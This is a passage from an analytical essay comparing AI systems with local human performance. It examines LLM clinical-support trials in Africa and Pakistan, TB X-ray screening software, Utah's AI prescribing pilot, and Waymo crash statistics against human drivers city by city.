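Some of the gap may be due to length. Rutunda and colleagues think the raters favoured the models' structured and comprehensive answers over the clinicians' brief ones. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material, but only 3.38 for including everything important. They received a fixed fee per answer, so they earned nothing extra by writing more. A doctor advising a health worker by phone might also sensibly say only what to do next. But a brief answer can still hurt a patient if it leaves out a danger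 sign.

The local baseline was what a health worker would have done without advice, and nobody scored that. The clinicians' answers were not a substitute for it either, because they simulated a remote advice service that the health workers did not have. An LLM might therefore improve care by more than the 0.83 points suggest, or not at all if health workers ignore it.

A trial in Pakistan tested qualified doctors on written cases. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the results for 58 doctors, all of whom had first been trained to use AI. The training took 20 hours, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial. The researchers randomly chose which doctors could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave everyone 75 minutes for up to six cases. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, and those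 with only their usual resources scored 42.6%. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who could consult it, although LUMS reports that the doctors beat it in 31% of cases.

An earlier trial with 50 American doctors found almost no benefit from GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. The Pakistani doctors started much lower and had more room to improve, which fits the idea that the same tool helps more where the baseline is worse. But they also had training and a newer model, and may have had different cases, so we can't tell from the two trials which of these differences mattered. Doctors in both trials received the symptoms already written down, whereas in a clinic someone has to ask the right questions first.

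### Notes from real visits

Penda Health is a private network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. In 2025 the company gave about half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check their electronic notes during the visit. A green light means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert marks a possible danger, and the clinician must read it before going on.

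*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors reviewed the notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The effect grew once Penda, which runs the clinics, actively encouraged clinicians to use it.

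Korom and colleagues also estimate that the tool avoided one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits and one treatment error in every 13.9. Together with the percentages, these figures imply how common errors were without it:

diagnostic errors = (1 ÷ 18.1) ÷ 0.16 ≈ 35% of visits

treatment errors = (1 ÷ 13.9) ÷ 0.13 ≈ 55% of visits

Yet when Penda telephoned patients afterwards, only 4.3% of those who had seen a clinician without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinician had it. That difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the errors the reviewers counted therefore did not stop patients from feeling better. Many illnesses clear up by themselves, and some errors are trivial. Other errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated or prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic that helps resistant bacteria spread, do harm that would not show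 up in a phone call.

The reviewers also judged the notes without seeing the patients. A tool that asks for missing details will improve the notes even if the clinician would have given the same treatment without it. And 17 of the 18 people who wrote the study worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes independent evidence more valuable, though it doesn't make the study wrong.

### Doctors who examined the same patients

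Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with notes in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. They worked in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with community health extension workers, who also have a three-year diploma but train mainly for basic care and outreach. A health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, received comments from an LLM and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient independently, and afterwards compared the health worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. A software fault had disrupted the random ordering of the plans for early patients, so this comparison used 450 later ones.

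The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell slightly, from 38.3% to 35.8%, while the number of useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

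Academic doctors who only read the records thought the tool helped much more. For 59 patients whom the researchers had selected, they found that the share of plans with errors fell by 15.8 percentage points after revision. The doctors who had examined the same patients found a fall of only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure. The researchers had instructed the LLM to treat it as a low priority unless there were signs of serious heart disease, yet the sample of its advice in their paper starts with blood pressure. The academic reviewers had more training and may have been right that treatment would prevent later harm, but the doctors in the clinic may have known that a patient who came about a sore leg was unlikely to keep taking tablets for years.

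Laboratory results provided little evidence that the tool helped. The LLM's comments led health workers to order 27 more anaemia tests, of which one was positive, a lower rate than the 11% the researchers found when they screened patients broadly. The comments also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. The other would have been positive, and the health worker dropped it by mistake after the LLM advised confirming the result.

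In Kano, health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which of the LLM's suggested changes to make. Of all the changes it suggested, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 58% of those the health workers made. This matters because supporters of such tools often say that a human can reject bad advice.

Abaluck and colleagues mostly treat the doctor's plan as correct, but doctors make mistakes too. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor, so the cases were harder than their usual cases. Because the doctors treated everyone, the study can't show whether any patient would have been better off with the revised plan.

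### What happened to patients in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a larger and more direct test, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in Nature Medicine in 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult or to provide the clinics' usual care without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

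Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. *Treatment failure* meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Researchers often compare such figures by their odds, which are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. The raw odds ratio is:

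(102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) ≈ 1.08

A ratio above 1 means more failures with the tool. But when Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the ratio became 0.77, which means about a quarter fewer failures. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

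### Why the adjustment reversed the result

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups were split unevenly across clinics. They randomised officers rather than patients, and with only about six officers per clinic, chance could put most of a clinic's patients in one group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at the clinics where the tool group was concentrated, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

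An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic 2 | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients go to the clinic where more treatments fail. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In the real trial, the tool's estimated results were better at 14 of the 16 clinics, as expected if the same thing happened there. Differences between officers could have added to the effect.

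The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, and the random assignment of officers makes some adjustment necessary anyway. But it depends on a statistical model that had to separate the tool's effect from differences among 103 officers using only 196 failures, about two per officer. The exact figure of 0.77 therefore deserves little weight.

### What the trial can rule out

Suppose that 2% of treatments fail without the tool, so the odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204. At the upper end of the interval, the tool multiplies these odds by 1.08:

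odds with the tool = 0.0204 × 1.08 ≈ 0.0220

failure rate = 0.0220 ÷ 1.0220 ≈ 2.16%

The same calculation with 0.55 gives about 1.1%. The tool might therefore cause up to 1.6 more failures per 1,000 patients or prevent up to 9. Agweyu and colleagues' own model, which averages over the patients differently, gives a range from 1 more failure to 13 fewer.

The trial would not satisfy a regulator who insisted on proof that *r* ≤ *b*. That is a harsh test, because a tool exactly as safe as local clinicians would nearly always fail it. Researchers usually deal with this by setting a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest increase in harm that would still count as no worse. On the calculation above, the tool would pass with a margin of 2 extra failures per 1,000 but not with a margin of 1. Agweyu and colleagues set no margin in advance, so a regulator who chose one now could decide whether the tool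 passes. They call the tool safe in their summary, but their warning that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety is more accurate.

The evidence is also weaker for the worst harms. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were hospitalized. The interval for this comparison runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the tool nearly doubling the odds of death or hospitalization. Treatment failure counts a death and a second visit for the same cough equally, so a tool that prevented many second visits but caused a few deaths could still lower the rate of treatment failure.

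The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. The earlier Penda study found 13% fewer treatment errors. Even if every failure came from such an error, a 13% cut would lower the failure rate only from 2% to 1.74%. Detecting this takes about 42,600 patients in each group, by the sample-size formula used above for the AZT trials. The trial's researchers allowed for 50% more patients because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. The same allowance here brings the total to about 128,000. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave a similar figure of 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

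Even a trial of that size could miss some benefits. NPR describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who listened to a baby's heart because of a yellow alert and heard the sign of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said she would otherwise have diagnosed a cold and sent the child home. If she had done so and the baby had seemed well for 14 days, the trial might have recorded a success.

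### The 1,000 alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' decisions were justified in only 284 cases. Officers seem to have left a lot of good advice unused, so the tool might help patients more if officers trusted it more. In Kano, however, health workers often followed advice that took them further from the doctor's plan.

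A review of red alerts also can't show how often the tool gave a green light to a patient in danger. That mistake may be the more serious one if a green light makes officers less careful.

Safety ratings depend heavily on who does the rating. Penda's own staff audited 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no unsafe advice. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the same clinics in 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115, or 7.8%. If that were the true rate, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers evidently used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases.

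### Measuring the tool and the baseline in the same way

In the randomised trial, the panel also read the notes of 2,000 visits and preferred those written with the tool. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. But officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be the LLM's own writing. The researchers found no clear change in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the LLM cost.

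Better written answers or notes therefore don't show that a tool harms fewer patients than local clinicians do. To apply *r* ≤ *b*, a regulator has to measure both by the same outcome. The share of red alerts that were unsafe (4.2%) can't be compared directly with the share of treatments that failed (2%), because officers can ignore an unsafe alert and most visits with an error end well anyway. Scores for written answers are also hard to convert into a rate of harm.

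Process measures are still useful because they are quick and cheap, and researchers can use them to reject a tool that often recommends the wrong dose without waiting for anyone to fall ill. They are much better for ruling out a bad tool than for proving that a tool is good enough. They are more convincing when researchers already know how an error leads to harm, as when a patient with malaria goes untreated.

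It also matters whose baseline a regulator uses. Before it had AI, Penda used simple automatic reminders to raise its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from the national level of about 40% to over 90%. Its 2% failure rate may be well below the rate in an average Kenyan clinic. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in weaker clinics, and the Pakistani trial gives some support for this. The Kano study is evidence against it, because doctors found errors in most of the health workers' plans and the LLM corrected few of them. A clinic with a poor baseline may also lack the tests and drugs needed to act on good advice.

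LLMs also change faster than researchers can run trials. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and its results appeared about a year later. By then, developers had released much more capable models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time. A newer model would probably do better, but it could also make different mistakes. The measured baseline stays useful longer than the result for any one tool, so a network like Penda could keep phoning a sample of patients and compare each new version with that baseline.

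No regulator applied any of these tests. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. In *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, a commentary on the two Penda studies, the Kenyan surgeon Okumu (2026) worries that people will celebrate before the evidence is complete. Because nobody is required to check that evidence, clinics and their funders decide whether to use such a tool.

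### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Radiologists are scarce in many places where tuberculosis is common. Software can score a chest X-ray for how likely it is to show the disease, and people whose X-rays score above a chosen cut-off get a confirmatory test, usually of their sputum. WHO (2021) recommended that screening programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, although it rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* compares the software with human readers in the same studies, but gives only ranges of accuracy because WHO could not combine results across products and populations.

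WHO approves only products that meet the minimum accuracy in its *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, and it can remove a product that no longer complies. It approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The minimum is the same for every country, but each programme chooses its own cut-off.

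Suppose that with a low cut-off, the software flags 95% of people who have tuberculosis (its *sensitivity*) and clears 60% of people who don't (its *specificity*). With a high cut-off, it flags 80% and clears 90%. The table shows the results for a programme that screens 100,000 people.

| Share with tuberculosis | Cut-off | Cases flagged | Confirmatory tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Low | 1,900 | 41,100 |
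| 2% | High | 1,600 | 11,400 |
| 0.2% | Low | 190 | 40,110 |
| 0.2% | High | 160 | 10,140 |

Where 2% of the people screened have tuberculosis, the low cut-off finds 300 more cases than the high one but needs 29,700 more tests, or 99 for each extra case. Where 0.2% have it, the low cut-off finds only 30 more cases and needs 999 more tests for each. If a health service thinks that finding one more case is worth up to 300 tests, it should use the low cut-off where more than about 0.7% of the people screened have tuberculosis and the high one elsewhere, even though the software and the value of a patient are the same in both places.

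The best cut-off also depends on how many tests a laboratory can do. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, emphasises this capacity as well as accuracy. Suppose the first place's programme can do only 12,000 tests. It can test everyone flagged by the high cut-off and find up to 1,600 cases, but the low cut-off flags far more people than it can test, and if it picks among them at random it will find only about 555. The high cut-off is then better for the programme, but 300 people with tuberculosis are missed because the laboratory is too small. That limit reflects a difference in wealth rather than in disease, and a donor could remove it by paying for more tests.

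Accuracy also varies by place. Scott and colleagues (2025) note that chest X-rays have low specificity where many people have HIV or have had tuberculosis. A cut-off that clears 90% of healthy people in one district may therefore clear far fewer in another. allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* (2026) reports that South Africa has used AI in a programme that screened more than 450,000 people from 33 mobile clinics. It recommends testing such tools on data from the rural and urban clinics that will use them, then adjusting the criteria.

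Screening programmes give better evidence about the local rule than scores for written answers do, because a laboratory test can confirm whether a person has the disease. But programmes normally test only the people whom the software flags, so they learn about false alarms but not missed cases unless they also test a sample of people below the cut-off. Diagnostic accuracy also doesn't measure patient outcomes, since a correct diagnosis helps only if the patient gets treatment.

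### Utah's prescribing pilot

Rich places are also testing care that does not need a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and check a weekly sample from then on. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

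Utah gives its AI more independence than Penda did in Kenya, where clinical officers made every decision themselves. But Utah limits the AI to a minor condition and to drugs that rarely do serious damage, while AI Consult advised on everything from coughs to malaria. The early reviews can catch only common errors. By the rule of thumb used above for vaccine side effects, if physicians find no serious error in 100 patients, the true rate is probably below 3%, and if they find none in 500, it is probably below 0.6%. That could still mean up to 6 serious errors in every 1,000 patients, which may be good enough for an acne cream but not for a drug that can kill.

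A clinic without a doctor can't carry out the first stage on its own, but a country could do so with reviewers elsewhere. Rutunda and colleagues paid senior Rwandan doctors $9.17 for each question they assessed, so 500 reviews at that price would cost less than $5,000. But if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked an LLM one question every working day, reviewing every answer would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that fee. Loosening oversight in stages is therefore at least as useful for a poor country as for a rich one.

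A physician's approval is still a process measure. To find out whether patients do as well as they would after an ordinary visit, Utah would have to contact them some weeks later, as the Kenyan researchers did, and ask people who had seen a doctor the same questions.

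## Driverless cars compared with human drivers city by city

Regulators rarely have measurements of both *r* and *b* from the same streets. Driverless taxis in the United States are an exception, because states keep detailed crash records and Waymo, the largest operator, publishes its driverless mileage for each city.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American research body that car insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion human miles in four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The study left out interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. The rates below are crashes per million miles, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

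| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |
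| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |

Teoh and colleagues give a range only for the four cities combined. The other ranges are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rates are exact, which is reasonable because those rates are based on billions of miles of driving.

A regulator can learn almost nothing from the Austin result. Waymo had about two crashes, as many as human drivers would have had over the same distance. Even no crashes would have proved little, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would drive that far without a crash about 15% of the time.

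Waymo's advantage over human drivers differs between Phoenix and San Francisco mostly because the human crash rates differ. Waymo's crash rate was 1.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, a gap that could be due to chance. The human rate in San Francisco was only about half the human rate in Phoenix. Even at its Phoenix rate, Waymo would have been only 54% below the human rate in San Francisco.

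But San Francisco's drivers may appear twice as safe only because California records fewer of its minor crashes. Arizona's police records include crashes with as little as $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000, and Waymo says that California's records also systematically miss crashes without injuries. Consistent with this, 53% of the recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area caused an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix. For these more serious crashes, the human rates are nearly equal, at 1.28 and 1.36 per million miles. Waymo's rate for them is 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 82% lower in Phoenix, although the San Francisco figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

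### Deciding which crashes count

For most of the study period, federal rules made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, including a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers rarely report such minor contact. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all human drivers' crashes and a third of those with injuries are never reported to the police.

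Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They answered "yes" for 25 of the 372 public-road crashes of driverless Waymo cars in their data, and "maybe" for 39. The table includes only these 64. Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate if they had counted all 372 crashes, and 88% lower if they had counted only the 25 clear cases.

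Judging which crashes are reportable is subjective, but a second attempt gave a similar result. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to apply a similar test to the same kind of reports. The model classed 26.8% of them as reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its crash rate would still be about 60% below the human rate.

### Why Waymo's own figures differ

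Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Its ranking of the cities differs greatly from the IIHS ranking. San Francisco, where IIHS found a modest advantage, is Waymo's best city, with 90% fewer injury crashes.

The IIHS and Waymo figures differ partly because they count different kinds of crashes. The IIHS figure of 35% includes crashes that only damaged vehicles, while Waymo focuses on injuries. Counting only injury crashes raises the IIHS figure for San Francisco to 76%.

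The two sides also handle unreported crashes differently. IIHS removed minor Waymo crashes, including some in which a person complained of pain but left the scene. Waymo keeps its own minor injury crashes and raises the human count instead. It uses a federal estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the correction is:

true human rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

This raises the human rate by 47%. The next table shows the IIHS injury figures with the same correction, beside Waymo's benchmarks, all per million miles.

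| City | Human rate, IIHS | Human rate, IIHS, corrected | Human rate, Waymo | Waymo's own rate | Difference Waymo reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.11 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% lower |

After the correction, the two human rates agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is still 3.6 times the IIHS rate, most likely because Waymo and the IIHS define the local area differently. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other nearby places, though Waymo's service covered little more than the city itself during the study. Waymo starts from crash records for the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which are often crowded districts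 where people crash more. Waymo also excludes lorries and buses from its human figures, but it does so in every city, so this can't explain why San Francisco differs.

Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the area used for the human baseline. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco is 90% lower than the city's own benchmark, but would be 64% lower than the corrected IIHS rate.

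Waymo's method is the better way to estimate what would have happened if people had driven the same trips. But as a rule for granting permission, it allows more crashes where the streets are more dangerous. A car with 6 injury crashes per million miles would pass in San Francisco, even though that is three times the average human driver's rate in Phoenix.

Both comparisons exclude freeways, so road type does not explain the disagreement. But neither fully matches driving conditions on the remaining roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that IIHS counted happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more late at night.

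### Newer cars and empty seats

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's numbers might look less impressive beside new cars with modern safety features. This is the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen warned about. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo tested for this effect over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years. By these figures, the newer human-driven cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, so the age of the cars accounts for little of Waymo's advantage. However, Waymo helped write the study, and its claim rate is based on only two injury claims.

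Empty cars explain more of the difference, because a human-driven car always has at least one person who can get hurt, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count had nobody inside. Jang found that 66% of human crashes caused an injury, compared with 28% of driverless ones, and that empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. The gap is in how often a crash hurts someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat, and that its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off. This is a good reply because the 82% figure matches the one for injuries.

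Empty driving also matters because a car with nobody in it replaces no human trip. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo carried passengers for 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles it drove in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, or about 1.9 miles driven for each mile with a passenger. If that ratio held everywhere, Waymo's cars would have 66% fewer injury crashes per mile with a passenger than people driving themselves, compared with 82% fewer when all of Waymo's miles are counted. The correction is smaller if passengers would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, since taxis also drive some miles empty.

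Total injuries could still rise if robotaxis replaced train journeys or walks. But Waymo's cars have 18% of the human injury rate, so when they replace trips that people would otherwise have driven, they would have to drive more than 5.5 miles for each human mile replaced before injury crashes increased.

The records also show roughly who bears the remaining risk. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes and could easily be chance. Over its longer record, Waymo had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65, and 7 with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. On these figures, Waymo meets even a rule that forbids extra risk for any group of road users.

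Waymo's injury rate varies less across cities than the human benchmark. The highest Waymo rate is about 1.7 times the lowest, while the highest human rate is 3.4 times the lowest. Waymo's rates in Atlanta and Los Angeles are almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.86, but they are 87% below the human benchmark in Atlanta and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Under a relative threshold, Waymo would get more credit in Atlanta because human drivers there have a higher injury rate, even though its cars are about equally safe in both cities.

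### How many miles a new city needs

Suppose a regulator wants an 80% chance of confirming, at the usual level of statistical significance, that a driverless car is safer than local drivers. If *b* is the human crash rate and *q* is the car's rate as a fraction of it, the distance needed is roughly:

miles = 1.96 ÷ [*b* × (1 − √*q*)²]

The formula assumes that crashes happen independently and that officials already know *b*. It gives slightly too few miles when the expected number of crashes is very small. The table uses a rate of 2 injury crashes per million miles, which is close to the human benchmark in Phoenix. It uses a tenth of that rate for serious injuries and the American average of one death per 74 million miles for deaths.

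| Outcome | Car is 80% safer | Car is 50% safer | Car is 10% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.2 million miles | 11 million | 370 million |
| Serious injury | 32 million | 114 million | 3.7 billion |
| Death | 470 million | 1.7 billion | 55 billion |

If a driverless car is much safer than human drivers, injury data can show this fairly quickly. Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March 2026, and it said this was enough for a statistically significant result there. It also reports 100% fewer serious injuries in Atlanta through June, but this is much weaker evidence. Human drivers would have had about two crashes with serious injuries over that distance, so a car no safer than they are could have had none by luck. Even Waymo's 271 million miles across all its cities are too few to compare deaths.

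Insurers have a method for places with short records. They combine a city's own crash rate with the average elsewhere:

estimate = *Z* × own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate

The weight *Z* rises towards 1 as the city's record grows. Jang, in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied a version of this to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities and got weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each city's best estimate came from the other cities. With a weight of 0.12, the IIHS figure for Austin would drop from 3.60 to about 1.56 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 3.48. Waymo's later record in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes, suggests that the lower figure would have been the better estimate.

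Borrowing evidence this way works only if the new city resembles the old ones. Jang also tried to use roads and traffic to measure how similar cities are, but calculated that companies would have to operate in about twelve cities before anyone could tell whether the measure improved predictions.

### RAND's model and what followed

In 2017, when driverless taxis had almost no track record, Kalra and Groves published a model at the RAND Corporation that compared two policies for the United States. One allowed automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they were 75% or 90% safer. In the model, the cars improved over time, and early use could speed up the improvement. Across hundreds of scenarios, the early policy saved more lives over the long run, in some cases hundreds of thousands more.

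The record since then supports part of this argument. Waymo did not wait for perfection, and it estimates that its cars have already avoided about 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. But Waymo never had to choose between releasing a barely safer car and accepting a long delay. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2017 study by two of them, which found that the Google project that became Waymo, with human supervisors aboard, already had 64% fewer crashes than human drivers. The company then expanded slowly, one area at a time. Its success is therefore evidence for introducing a much safer car gradually, but we can learn little from it about what would happen if millions of cars were 10% safer.

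A threshold of 10% would also have been impossible to check. By the calculation above, confirming an advantage that small takes about 370 million miles for injuries and 55 billion miles for deaths. A regulator who adopted it in 2017 would have had to rely on simulations and the maker's arguments.

Releasing a driverless car too early may also delay the safer one that would have followed, if one terrible crash can end a programme. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes later shut down.

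### Whether human driving is too low a bar

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, texting or speeding. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* says that being safer than humans is better than nothing but still an unpleasant standard. It also points to harms that crash counts omit, such as cars that block ambulances, pass school buses or park in cycle lanes, and argues that public transport would save more lives. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says human drivers are a reasonable starting point but robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they spread.

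Waymo defends the human average as the right comparison for measuring how its cars change road safety today. In its own testing, it also uses a model of a sober, attentive driver, similar to the competent and careful driver in the United Nations rules. It can't turn that model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

Still, the record allows a rough test. If dangerous drivers do a tenth of all driving, they would have to cause about 84% of all injury crashes for the other drivers to match Waymo's injury rate, which is 18% of the average. If they cause less than that, Waymo is safer than the careful majority too. The objection is therefore weak against Waymo's present record on city streets.

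The case against using average human performance as a legal threshold is much stronger. In San Francisco, a rival could have ten times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo and still match Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. A rule such as positive risk balance would allow that rival to operate, even though a far safer service already runs on the same streets. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new system with the best one available locally, as railways do under GAMAB. That could leave the first company without competitors for some years, so the regulator might let newcomers run a small fleet while they catch up.

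### The freeway ban in California

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway trips in May 2026 after its cars had trouble with construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company filed a recall in June describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed work zones. Waymo changed the software and began gradually resuming the trips in late July.

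On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, finding that they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The cars may not return until Waymo shows that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states but continued its service on ordinary streets.

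Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in these incidents and that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles to analyse separately. Nobody had shown that *r* was below *b* on freeways, so the ban does not conflict with the local rule.

The department might have been right even if the freeway average had been good. The people most at risk were construction workers, who gained nothing from the rides. The fault was also specific and came back after an attempted repair. Three cars made the same mistake at one closure, which shows how a software fault can affect a whole fleet. A human driver who kept entering closed work zones could expect to lose their licence, however good the rest of their record was.

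The best argument against the ban is that human drivers also crash into work zones, and the department gave no figures for how often. If Waymo's cars crash into them less often, sending passengers back to human drivers could put more workers in danger. A comparison would have been useful, but waiting for enough crashes to make one would have left workers at risk in the meantime. The ban was also narrow, since it left in place the service with the well-documented safety record, and it can end once Waymo fixes the fault.

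### Countries with more dangerous roads

The comparisons above all cover a single company's cars in large, well-mapped American cities with little snow. Companies also run driverless taxis in China and the Gulf states. To judge those services in the same way, researchers would need crash reports, driverless mileage for each city and human crash rates from the same roads. Even in the United States, Waymo's competitors do not publish enough mileage data for such a comparison.

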